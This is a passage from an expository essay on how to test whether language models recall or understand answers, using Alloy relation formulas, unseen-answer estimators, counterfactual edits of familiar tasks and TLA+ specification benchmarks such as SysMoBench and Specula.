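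Using both methods would be more informative than using either alone. If a model listed fifteen correct formulas in one answer but kept returning the same one in separate requests, a natural explanation would be that it was rewriting that formula, though a strong tendency to give one formula first would produce the same result. If separate requests produced many formulas that no short series of rewrites connects, a single stored formula could not explain them. The model might still have stored several, or built new ones from familiar parts.

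### Estimating the answers not yet seen

Separate requests also make it possible to estimate how many answers a model could give but has not given yet. Biologists have the same problem when they want to know how many species a survey has missed. They look at the species that they saw only once, because a sample with many of these has probably missed others that are equally rare. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new is

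(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers fifteen times. The answers fall into six groups, of sizes 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three groups contain a single answer, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%. If one of those three answers had repeated the most common one, the estimate would have been 13%.

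A related formula, Good–Toulmin, estimates how many new types will appear if we take *t* times as many observations again:

*t* × *f*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sup>2</sup> × *f*<sub>2</sub> + *t*<sup>3</sup> × *f*<sub>3</sub> − …

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen once, *f*<sub>2</sub> the number seen twice, and so on. Five more requests (*t* = 1/3) should produce about 0.8 new answers. For fifteen more (*t* = 1), the formula gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, which cannot be right if the next answer has a 20% chance of being new. With such small samples, these estimates are only rough guides.

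These estimates also cannot be used on the lists from the 2025 experiment, because Hong and colleagues asked for unique formulas. A model that follows this instruction writes each formula only once. For a list of 20 formulas, the Good–Turing estimate is then 20/20, a 100% chance that the next formula will be new, regardless of what the model has learned.

Separate requests would avoid this. In the simplest case, a model chooses among *K* equally likely answers, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the expected number still unseen after *n* requests as *K* × (1 − 1/*K*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The irreflexivity formula has 32 versions, so a program that made each of the five choices by tossing a coin would, in twenty requests, write about 15 different correct formulas and leave about 17 unseen. A model with a strong default would write fewer different ones.

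The estimate also depends on which answers we treat as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies these methods to the output of language models. When close paraphrases count as different, almost every further output is new, and the total has no clear limit. When they count as the same, the estimated total is about 191 for one task and 550 for another. An estimate from R1's list would also depend on this choice.

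The largest application so far is by Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of twenty mathematical theorems, and counted two names as one theorem if they led to the same reference page. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But GPT-4o had more rare answers, and its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5.

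Li and colleagues tested the method by using part of the data to predict how many new theorems would appear in the rest. The predictions were accurate for up to three times as many further answers as they were based on, but the published totals extrapolate to a hundred times as many, which the test does not cover. The method also treats the twenty theorems in a list as independent observations, although a model is unlikely to name the same theorem twice in one list.

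Li and colleagues note that one can know a theorem's name without understanding the theorem. An estimate for Alloy formulas would be similarly limited. The coin-tossing program has 32 correct formulas available, but it contains no information about which relations are irreflexive.

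## Do the answers hold up when names or meanings change?

A tester can look for recall by changing a familiar task. If a tester asked the coin-tossing program for relations in which exactly one object points to itself, it would still write its 32 formulas for irreflexivity, all of which would be wrong. A model that relied on stored answers would make similar mistakes.

Asking for exactly one object that points to itself is a meaning-altering change. A meaning-preserving change, such as rewording the description or renaming the relation, leaves the correct answers correct. Recall and understanding predict opposite results:

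| Change to the task | A model that recalls | A model that understands |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving | May fail, because the task no longer resembles the stored one | Still answers correctly |
| Meaning-altering | Gives the familiar answer, which is now wrong | Gives a new answer |

A tester needs to change both the names and the meanings, because a weak model may fail after any edit, and a model that has stored many versions of a task may still answer correctly when the task is reworded.

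### Reversing the conclusion of transitivity

In a transitive relation, if x is related to y and y to z, then x is related to z. Suppose the description says instead that z is related to x. The formulas without variables are:

```
r.r in r     -- transitive: if two steps lead from x to z, so does one arrow
r.r in ~r    -- altered: if two steps lead from x to z, an arrow leads from z back to x
```

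A ring of three objects, with arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, has the altered property but is not transitive. Two steps lead from A to C, from B to A and from C to B. The altered property requires the reverse of each of these, and those are exactly the three arrows in the ring. Transitivity fails because there is no arrow from A to C. If we reverse the arrow from C to A, the relation becomes transitive and the altered property fails.

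The Analyzer can therefore sort a model's answers by comparing each with both formulas. An answer equivalent to `r.r in ~r` is correct, one equivalent to `r.r in r` is the familiar answer, and anything else is a different mistake. If a model wrote twenty formulas by rewriting a stored definition of transitivity, most of its wrong answers should be equivalent to `r.r in r`, however different they look.

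The altered property already appears in some textbooks. They call a relation that has it circular (the 2025 experiment uses that word for something else) and ask students to prove that any reflexive and circular relation is an equivalence relation. A correct answer could therefore also come from memory. Newly generated properties avoid this problem.

### New names and new rules

A tester can also replace the names with invented ones. With the declaration `sig Vosk { trell: set Vosk }`, the task might be to state that if x trells y and y trells z, then x trells z. The answer is `trell.trell in trell`. This is a weak test of understanding, since a model can put new names into a stored pattern. It is weaker still if the prompt contains the word "transitive", which may be enough to trigger the stored pattern. Failure would be more informative than success, because it would suggest that the model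 depends on particular wording.

Redefining an operator is more demanding. Suppose the prompt redefines `a in b`, for this task only, to mean that `a` contains everything in `b`, the reverse of the usual meaning. Transitivity is now written `r in r.r`. The usual formula, `r.r in r`, now means that wherever there is an arrow, a two-step path also leads from its start to its end. A relation with a single arrow from A to B is transitive, because there are no two-step paths to check, but it does not satisfy this new condition. The tester has to swap the two sides back before running the Analyzer, which uses only the usual meaning.

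*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) made such counterfactual tasks well known. Models had to add numbers in base nine, for example, or write Python for lists numbered from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse than on the ordinary versions, though usually better than chance. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that two small models still had this weakness when given problems with rules that contradicted what they had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one.

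### Rewording without changing the meaning

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, reworded problems with the kind of rule that turns one Alloy formula into another. Their method, Logifus, produced a set of 1,108 questions called LogiQAte. The part closest to Alloy has 272 questions in first-order logic, each of which asks whether a conclusion follows from some premises in English. Logifus rewrites the premises with rules such as double negation and De Morgan's laws. These are the scores without worked examples in the prompt:

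| Model | Original premises | Rewritten premises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 69% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 61% |

The original questions come from a public collection released in 2022, so the models may well have seen them. Two students got almost everything right in both versions.

GPT-5's large drop is evidence of recall only if the rewritten premises mean the same as the originals, and in one published example the meaning changes. "Humans are mammals" becomes a sentence that says, roughly, that it is false that if something is not an animal, some human is not a mammal. An "if" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the new sentence says that all humans are mammals and also that something exists that is not an animal. Whatever followed from the original premise still follows,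 but a conclusion that did not follow before might follow now. Similarly, an example from the questions about families replaces "brother" with "sister-in-law's husband", who could also be the husband of a wife's sister.

Two people checked the rewrites and usually agreed, so most rewrites may be sound. But sentences with several negations are harder to follow, so the drop in scores reflects this difficulty as well as any dependence on familiar wording.

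Borah and colleagues also ran a membership inference test on Llama 3.1 8B. The test detected memorised text with 56–59% success on the rewritten logic questions and 49–53% on the originals, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that rewording makes the model rely more on memorised patterns. However, Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, before the questions were rewritten, so it cannot have trained on the new versions. The higher figure probably reflects something else, such as the style of the sentences.

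Researchers have used the same approach on programming tasks. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. They reworded the instructions or replaced variable names with random ones, in five increasingly strong versions, and calculated for each item

sensitivity = largest drop in performance from one version to the next

The idea is that a model's performance collapses suddenly on memorised material but declines gradually on material it has learned to generalise from. StarCoder reached a value of about 0.8 on APPS, a large set of programming problems, whereas most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. Every model had a value below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their repairs, although researchers had often suspected that it was in the training data.

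Djiré and colleagues think the models may have learned general patterns from CVEFixes. But they caution that high sensitivity can mean that a model lacks the knowledge to solve the reworded task, and that low sensitivity can result from heavy duplication, if a model has seen an item so often that it tolerates small changes to it. A model that gives the same answer to every version also has a sensitivity of zero, whether or not it understands anything.

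Duplication matters most for Alloy, because short definitions such as `r.r in r` appear online with many different relation names. A model that only recalled them would probably still answer correctly after the relations were renamed.

### Edits that change the answer

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles, with different answers from the originals. In one original, the solver must measure exactly four litres using jugs of other sizes. In an altered version, one jug already contains four litres, so no pouring is needed.

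Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested eleven models and describe their accuracy on the original puzzles as "near-perfect". On the altered puzzles, OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five open models scored between 22% and 50%, and gained 5 to 10 points when the prompt told them not to use memorised solutions or make assumptions. The researchers call the typical failure "phantom recall", in which a model confidently repeats a solution that no longer fits. However, they classify single reasoning steps by type of logical fault, so their detailed error counts do not show how many of the wrong answers were solutions to the original puzzles.

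Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found a similar pattern in newer models and used a better design. They collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each version ten times without extended reasoning. A hundred people answered six questions each.

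| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered riddles easier, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain why the models did worse on them. In about 91% of their errors on these riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model could recite more of a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and less likely to solve the altered version (0.76). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no connection. Recall can explain this pattern, but general ability cannot easily do so, because a more able model should do better on both versions.

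Some of the nine models failed this way more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time across both versions and usually noticed that the trick was gone. The question "How is this possible?" may also have caused some of the other models' failures, because it implies that there is something to explain.

If a model is recalling an answer, it will give the original one even after the text has been changed to make that answer wrong. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers while keeping the relationships between them.

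When a question required reasoning and its answer had changed, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious texts. But only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers repeated the real-world answer. When the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine models showed a clear drop. Familiar content therefore seems to help models in some way other than supplying the answer, perhaps by making a text easier to follow. So a lower score after renaming an Alloy relation would not prove that the model had stored the formula.

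The low rate of repeated answers is consistent with the riddle results, because the texts in MemoReason contain all the facts a model needs and the questions are not famous. An altered definition of transitivity is more like an altered riddle, because it is short and almost identical to a sentence in many textbooks.

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose towards half, then partly recovered as it rose further, so a mixture of real and invented facts was harder than entirely invented ones. A similar test in Alloy would name the relation `ancestor`, which suggests transitivity, and then ask for the reversed property.

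Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made both kinds of change to the same questions. They used school mathematics problems and three small models that had trained on R1's outputs. For each model, they selected the problems that it had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing out any reasoning. They then either changed one number, so that the answer changed, or reworded the problem. The largest model gave these results in English:

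| Change | What the figure counts | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Old answer at least once in ten attempts | 32% | 20% |
| Rewording | Correct answer at least once in ten attempts | 81% | 99% |

The model apparently remembered some answers and worked out others. The figures for the old answer probably overestimate how much it remembered, since about 10% of the number changes left the correct answer the same, and a model has many chances to give the old answer by accident in ten attempts. The 81% is also hard to interpret, because a model that solved a problem once in ten attempts may fail the next ten even if the wording stays the same.

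### Other explanations for failing or passing

An altered task may be harder than the original. The formula `r.r in ~r` has one more operator than `r.r in r`, and a model with no stored answer to either could still make more mistakes on the longer one.

Invented names can cause errors unrelated to logic. A common name such as `Node` is often a single token, while a model may have to produce `trell` in two or three pieces and get them right every time. Using ordinary words in strange roles, as in `sig Spoon { cloud: set Spoon }`, can help check for this. If scores fall only with invented names, splitting those names into tokens is a likely cause.

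A model may also take the edit for a typing error. One PHANTOM RECALL puzzle alters a problem in which three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random. In the original, the chance that at least two collide is 3/4, because the ants avoid each other in only two of the eight possible combinations. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they cannot collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, and one gave its reading of the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a reasonable interpretation of a confusing sentence, and some people would read it the same way.

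Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, studied this with 164 altered mathematics problems and puzzles. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model treated the infertility as temporary and used the Fibonacci numbers, the answer to the classic puzzle. To separate such overrides from misreadings, the researchers calculated accuracy only for answers whose reasoning included the new condition at the start.

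By this measure, Qwen3-32B solved 74% of the altered puzzles without extended reasoning and only 38% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% to 66%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 70%. More reasoning can therefore give a model more opportunities to disregard the edit. The reasoning models did better in PHANTOM RECALL, but that study compared different models, whereas Jang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model. They also tested both models from the 2025 Alloy experiment. Counting all answers, R1 solved 51% of the altered puzzles and o3-mini 39%.

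Telling a model that the edit is deliberate helps only a little. When the prompt said that the problem contained no typos and that the model had to follow the instructions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered competition problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording. Its accuracy on the original problems was 75%.

The sentence "if x is related to y and y to z, then z is related to x" looks like a mistyped definition of transitivity. An Alloy prompt should therefore say that the order is intentional and ask the model to describe a relation with this property before writing a formula. If the model describes the ring of three objects and then writes `r.r in r`, it has not misread the task.

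A model can also pass by recalling the familiar answer and repairing it. It might start from `r.r in r` and add `~` because the conclusion is reversed. This requires identifying which part of the formula expresses the conclusion and what `~` does, so recall alone is not enough, but the model does not have to work out the rest of the formula. Edits that affect several parts of a formula would make such repairs harder, though they would also make the task harder for a model that understands it.

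### A two-by-two design

A control group can deal with the problem of difficulty. The tester makes the same kind of edit to familiar and unfamiliar properties, which gives four groups of tasks: the original and edited versions of each kind. An unfamiliar partner for transitivity might be "if three steps lead from x to w, then two steps also lead from x to w", or `r.r.r in r.r`. Reversing its conclusion adds one `~`, as it does for transitivity, and gives `r.r.r in ~(r.r)`. The edited property is true of a ring of five objects, but the original is not.

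If neither version of the unfamiliar property is in the training data, a lower score on the altered one shows how much difficulty the edit itself adds. Any further drop for the familiar property is what recall predicts. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. These numbers are invented:

| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar property | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
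| Unfamiliar property | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

The interaction is 35 − 10 = 25 points. If the drop had also been 35 points for the unfamiliar properties, the interaction would be zero, and the edit's difficulty could explain the whole effect.

The comparison is fair only if the edit makes both properties harder by the same amount. The tester could check this with people who know Alloy's operators but have not studied either property. The original tasks should also be about equally hard, because a score that starts near zero cannot fall much. They are not quite equally hard in the invented example, so the calculation is worth repeating with odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. The odds fall by a factor of 7.4 for the familiar properties and 1.6 for the unfamiliar ones, which supports the same conclusion.

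The riddle experiment comes close to this design. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining human answers can stand in for the unfamiliar row. But people and models differ in many other ways. Comparing riddles that a model could recite with riddles that it could not is more convincing, because the models are the same throughout.

An Alloy version would need many more properties than the 2025 experiment had. With eleven properties per group and one answer for each, the standard error of the invented 25-point interaction would be about 26 points, so chance alone could easily produce an interaction that large. With 100 properties per group, the standard error would be about 9 points.

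## Can the model write many answers for a property nobody has published?

A property that someone makes up by hand, such as `r.r.r in r.r`, may already be in a textbook, as the altered version of transitivity was. A program can generate many new properties and compare each one with a list of known ones. If a model then writes many correct formulas for a property not on the list, given only an English description, it is unlikely to have recalled them.

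### Making a new property

The program needs a grammar, which is a set of rules for building formulas out of smaller parts. A very small one for Alloy could be:

```
Formula  →  Rel in Rel
Rel      →  r  |  iden  |  ~Rel  |  Rel.Rel  |  Rel & Rel
```

The program starts with `Formula` and picks alternatives at random until only Alloy symbols are left. It might draw `~r.r in r`, which means that if x points to y and to z, then y points to z. Logicians call such a relation Euclidean, so the tester has to discard this formula. The next draw might be `~r.r in r.r`, which expresses a property with no standard name. It means that if x points to y and to z, then two steps lead from y to z.

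The Analyzer can compare each new formula with every named property, and the tester keeps the formula only if every comparison produces a counterexample. For example, two objects that point only to each other satisfy `~r.r in r.r` but not the Euclidean property. The tester should also discard formulas that are true of every relation, such as `r & iden in r`, and formulas that become a named property when all the arrows are reversed.

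Next, someone has to describe the property in English without using its symbols: "Whenever an object points to two objects, which may be the same object, two steps lead from the first of these to the second." Without the clause "which may be the same object", a model could take "two objects" to mean two different objects. Its formula would then be true when the only arrow runs from A to B, whereas the correct formula is false because it requires two steps from B back to B. The description would be at fault for this error.

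The model then writes twenty formulas, as in the 2025 experiment, and the Analyzer checks them. These would all be correct:

```
~r.r in r.r
all x, y, z: S | x->y in r and x->z in r implies y->z in r.r
all x: S | x.r->x.r in r.r
all y: S | (r.y).r in y.r.r
no (~r.r - r.r)
```

Routine rules can turn one of these formulas into another, so a long list is no more impressive here than it was for irreflexivity. It is more useful to measure the share of new properties for which the model writes at least one correct formula, because a model that can only rewrite existing formulas has none to start from when the property is new.

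### How many properties are there?

The earlier figure of 104 patterns for relations on three objects comes from Burnside's lemma. Three objects allow nine possible arrows, so there are 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 relations, many of which differ only in the objects' names. For each of the six ways of renaming the objects, we count the relations that stay unchanged. The average of these six counts is the number of patterns.

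| Renaming | Number of such renamings | Relations each leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1 | 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 |
| Swap two objects | 3 | 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 |
| Rotate all three | 2 | 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 |

A swap sorts the nine arrows into five groups, and a relation stays the same only if it contains all or none of each group, so each swap leaves 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 relations unchanged. The average number of unchanged relations is (512 + 3 × 32 + 2 × 8) / 6 = 104, which is also the number of patterns. These patterns allow 2<sup>104</sup> properties, and no corpus could contain formulas for more than a tiny fraction of them.

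Hardly any of these properties would make a reasonable task. One picked at random would be true of about 52 of the 104 patterns, and usually the only way to describe it would be to list those patterns. Short formulas can express only a tiny fraction of the properties. With sixteen symbols to choose from, there are at most 16<sup>10</sup> = 2<sup>40</sup> formulas of ten symbols, enough for one in every 2<sup>64</sup> properties, and most strings of ten symbols are not valid Alloy.

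Properties with short formulas tend to resemble published ones. For example, `~r.r in r.r` is the Euclidean property with one extra join, so a model could build it from familiar parts. A newly generated task can therefore rule out recall of the complete answer, but not recombination of known parts.

### Random formulas, into English and back

Writing English descriptions by hand is slow, and the writer may get them wrong. In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) had the model write the descriptions too. Their benchmark, ∀uto∃∨∧L, draws a formula from a grammar and asks a model to translate it into English. The same model is then given only the English, in a fresh conversation, and translates it back into a formula. A theorem prover checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

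In one example, the formula is p<sub>1</sub> ∧ p<sub>2</sub> ∧ p<sub>1</sub> (∧ means "and"), where p<sub>1</sub> stands for "it is raining today" and p<sub>2</sub> for "it was sunny yesterday". The model may drop the repetition and return p<sub>1</sub> ∧ p<sub>2</sub>, which the prover accepts.

Karia and colleagues generated about 85,000 different expressions, with 500 at each level of complexity, and tested 17 models. The models did worse as the formulas grew. Beyond 20 operators, none preserved the meaning more than half the time, except on one very regular type of formula that the researchers had used to tune their prompts. Misplaced brackets were a common fault. In a smaller test of about 400 formulas, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 could not reliably preserve the meaning either. These results are dated, so we can infer little from them about what current models can do.

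The first-order formulas are also less varied than their number suggests, because all the quantifiers come at the front, as Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) explain in *∀uto∃val*, an earlier version of the work. The random content can be odd too. For example, one formula in the later paper becomes "Richard experiences a boom, and Yolonda engages in exercise".

A model can pass this test with a wrong description if its second translation happens to undo the first mistake. Karia and colleagues put the probability of this at

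(1 − *p*<sub>I</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) × *p*<sub>H</sub>

where *p*<sub>I</sub> and *p*<sub>A</sub> are the chances of translating correctly into English and back, and *p*<sub>H</sub> is the chance that a wrong description still leads to an equivalent formula. With values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.4%. But *p*<sub>H</sub> may be much higher than that, because the same model does both translations. Suppose a model thinks that `a in b` means that `a` contains `b`. It will describe `r.r in r` wrongly, and then turn its wrong description back into `r.r in r`. For Alloy, it would be safer to have a person check the English, or to use a different model for each direction.

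Later round-trip tests do not replace these results. *ITPEval* (2026) starts from the English text of 100 known theorems and has five models write each one formally, describe the result in English and formalise it again. The proof assistants Rocq and HOL Light accepted about a third of the outputs at both formal steps, and Lean 4 accepted about 11%. However, accepted code may still express a weaker theorem. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a version that checks equivalence. It works with any formal language that has a suitable equivalence test, so it could be adapted to Alloy.

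### True or false statements about sets

There is no need for a translation if the model only has to decide whether a formal statement is true. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025), in *On the logical skills of large language models*, generate statements which claim that there are sets with certain relations between them. For example:

```
there are sets X, Y, Z with  X ∈ Y,  Y ⊆ Z           -- true
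there are sets X, Y, Z with  X ∈ Y,  Y ⊆ Z,  Z ⊆ X   -- false
```

`∈` means "is an element of" and `⊆` means "is a subset of". In the second statement, X is an element of Y, therefore of Z, and therefore of X itself, which is impossible in standard set theory.

Ibragimov and colleagues prove that such a statement is false exactly when its relations form a cycle that includes "element of" or "proper subset of" (a subset that leaves something out). If there is no cycle, we can put the sets in order and make each one the set of all earlier ones, starting with the empty set: ∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}} and so on. Every set is then both an element and a proper subset of all later ones, so every required relation holds. A cycle made only of `⊆` does not make the statement false, because it only requires its sets to be equal.

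The tester can use the theorem to find the correct answer for a statement of any size, and can make the task harder by adding sets or conditions, or by lengthening the cycle in a false statement. The evaluations include both models from the Alloy experiment. But a yes-or-no answer is easy to guess, and a model that has worked out the theorem can answer every question by looking for cycles. That would be real reasoning, though it is a narrower skill than turning a description into a formula.

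### Reciting Raft or modelling Etcd

Real software is another source of tasks without a published answer. Etcd is a database that runs on several servers and uses the Raft protocol to keep them consistent. In Raft, the servers elect a leader that decides the order of changes. The paper on Raft includes a specification in TLA+, but Etcd's code has details that the specification doesn't cover.

According to SIGOPS, researchers asked Claude to write a TLA+ specification of Etcd's implementation. The result looked polished and ran without errors, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. Because that familiar specification was the wrong answer for Etcd, the mistake is much clearer evidence of recall than a correct definition of irreflexivity could be.

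*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with eleven systems, from a simple lock of about 200 lines of code to ZooKeeper's leader election, which has more than 5,000. It gives the model the source code and a list of the actions it has to include. The researchers accept that the code may have been in the training data, since an engineer would also study it first. More importantly, few of the systems have a published TLA+ specification, and those for Etcd describe the protocol rather than the code.

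The evaluation has four phases. TLC is a program that explores the states a TLA+ specification allows, and an invariant is a property that should hold in all of them. SIGOPS gives these results for leading models in 2026:

| Phase | What the testers measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the specification is valid TLA+ | Near 100% for most models |
| Runtime | How much of it TLC can execute without errors | 30–92% |
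| Conformance | Whether its actions match what the software does | About 46% on average |
| Invariants | How many required properties hold | About 41% on average |

To measure conformance, the testers run the real software and record its states. They split the record into single transitions, each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. TLC then checks whether the specification allows that action to lead from the first state to the second. Each action gets its own pass rate, so the testers can see where a specification differs from the code. They can't check actions that never occurred in the recorded runs, and they may miss errors in details that the record leaves out.

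ZooKeeper shows what goes wrong. Its servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and when a server changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both. In TLA+, where a prime marks the value after the action, the difference looks like this:

```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \union {newVote}                 -- Claude Sonnet
recvVotes' = [recvVotes EXCEPT ![sender] = newVote]     -- what the code does
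```

Claude's specification of ZooKeeper added every vote to a growing set, which is a common pattern in textbooks. This left outdated votes in the count, so the specification reached states that the software never enters. The specification also rejected any message from a later round. In ZooKeeper, a server in round 1 that receives a message from round 2 moves to round 2 and then processes the message, and this happens in every election.

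Scores vary widely around these averages. On invariants, the weakest model scored 16% and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%. A data file for SysMoBench's leaderboard gives the three strongest models 84–88% on conformance, although a comment in the file still labels its numbers as placeholders. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, most of them open-weight, on writing specifications from English descriptions. At best, only 26.6% of the outputs were valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed TLC. We therefore cannot assume that every model writes TLA+ fluently.

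The benchmark also covers a narrow range of systems. A review of it, also called *SysMoBench* (2026), points out that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on leader election and consensus. These are useful for detecting recitation because the textbook versions are so well known, but results on them are less informative about systems that have no famous formal model.

### What an agent with feedback can do

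The same research group built Specula, an agent that uses a language model to write and repair TLA+ specifications. SIGOPS reports that Specula reached full conformance and invariant scores on the existing benchmark tasks. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) then applied the four measures to five systems outside the original eleven, including MongoDB. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8.

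| Agent and model | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specula, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Specula, Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Specula, Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% |

To deal with recitation, Specula's agent begins by comparing the code with the reference paper to find where they differ, according to specula-org, which maintains the software. In Raft, for example, an entry counts as committed once most servers have stored it durably, whereas MongoDB can be set to accept entries that most servers hold only in memory. A rule recited from Raft would treat this deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found the change in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker rule that fits the code.

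The agent then compares its specification with recorded runs and repairs any mismatch. It could pass this comparison by making the specification permissive enough to accept every run, so Specula also has TLC check the repaired version against the invariants. In one case, a repair matched the recorded runs, but TLC found that it allowed a delayed message to delete a committed entry.

A perfect score is less surprising when the agent can use the same kinds of check while it works. Specula had to repair its specification for all 48 systems the researchers used it on, so the underlying model did not get everything right at the first attempt. But it usually corrected an error in one round, as we would expect of a model that can work out what a counterexample means.

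The bugs Specula found are stronger evidence of modelling than the scores. It found 249 in the 48 systems, 207 of them new. One was a deadlock (parts of a program waiting for each other forever) that had been in a GCC compiler library for at least five years. The deadlock came from a missing step in that library's code, which a specification copied from a textbook could not have revealed.

### Was the new task simply harder?

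As with edited tasks, a model may fail on a new property because the task is harder, not because it recalled its answers to familiar ones. The early results from SysMoBench leave both possibilities open. In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 100% conformance on the simple lock and 8% on Etcd when it wrote each specification directly from the code. Difficulty could explain the gap, since Etcd is about ten times as long and its protocol is far more complicated. Recall could also explain it, since a textbook model is nearly right for the lock but wrong for Etcd.

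Length alone can produce a steep fall. Suppose a model translates each operator correctly 98.3% of the time in each direction, and its errors are independent. A formula with five operators would then survive 84% of round trips, and one with twenty operators only 50%. The results of ∀uto∃∨∧L could therefore come from a model that translates every operator well but makes occasional errors.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found that models succeed less often as tasks get longer, even when the tasks need no new ideas. They asked models to count how often certain words occur in a paragraph and gave them five attempts at each task. R1 succeeded at least once in 95% of the tasks with one word and a short paragraph, but in only 35% of those with six words and a longer one. This drop is not a good reason to conclude that R1 had memorised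 the answers to the shorter tasks.

To separate the two explanations, each new property needs a familiar partner of similar difficulty, as in the two-by-two design but without editing a known task. `~r.r in r.r` has a good one:

```
~r.r in r.~r   -- familiar: if x points to y and z, then y and z both point to some w
~r.r in r.r    -- new: if x points to y and z, then y points to some w that points to z
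```

Computer scientists call the first the diamond property. The two formulas differ by one symbol, and their descriptions are about equally long. If a model does equally badly on both, the second property's novelty is not the problem. If it does well on the first and badly on the second, over many such pairs, difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap. Even then, the model may not have stored the formula, because practice with a property can make it easier to reason about, for people as well as models.

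Malek and colleagues made an even closer comparison, using the same logic in both tasks. They took a puzzle about chameleons of three colours, in which two animals of different colours both turn into the third colour when they meet. The well-known version starts with 13, 15 and 17 of each colour, and the chameleons can never all become the same colour. With 15, 15 and 17, the puzzle is trivial because the two equal groups can pair off. They then retold this trivial version as a story about football fans who change teams. All the models they tested did better on such retold versions than on the ones that looked like the famous puzzles. Since both required the same reasoning, difficulty can't easily explain the gap.

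A tester could make a similar comparison with software by changing ZooKeeper's code so that servers keep old votes, then asking a model to specify both versions. A specification with a growing set of votes would be wrong for the original code and right for the changed code. A model that wrote it both times would be following the textbook, while one struggling with the length of the code should make mistakes in both specifications.

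## Does the model recognise which formulas are equivalent?

A model that understands the formulas it writes should also be able to read them. Suppose a model has written twenty formulas for irreflexivity, of which fifteen are correct and five are valid Alloy with the wrong meaning. The tester opens a fresh conversation so that the model can't see how it produced the list. The tester then shows it two of the formulas and asks whether they are equivalent. If the model answers no, it must also describe a relation for which one formula is true and the other false.

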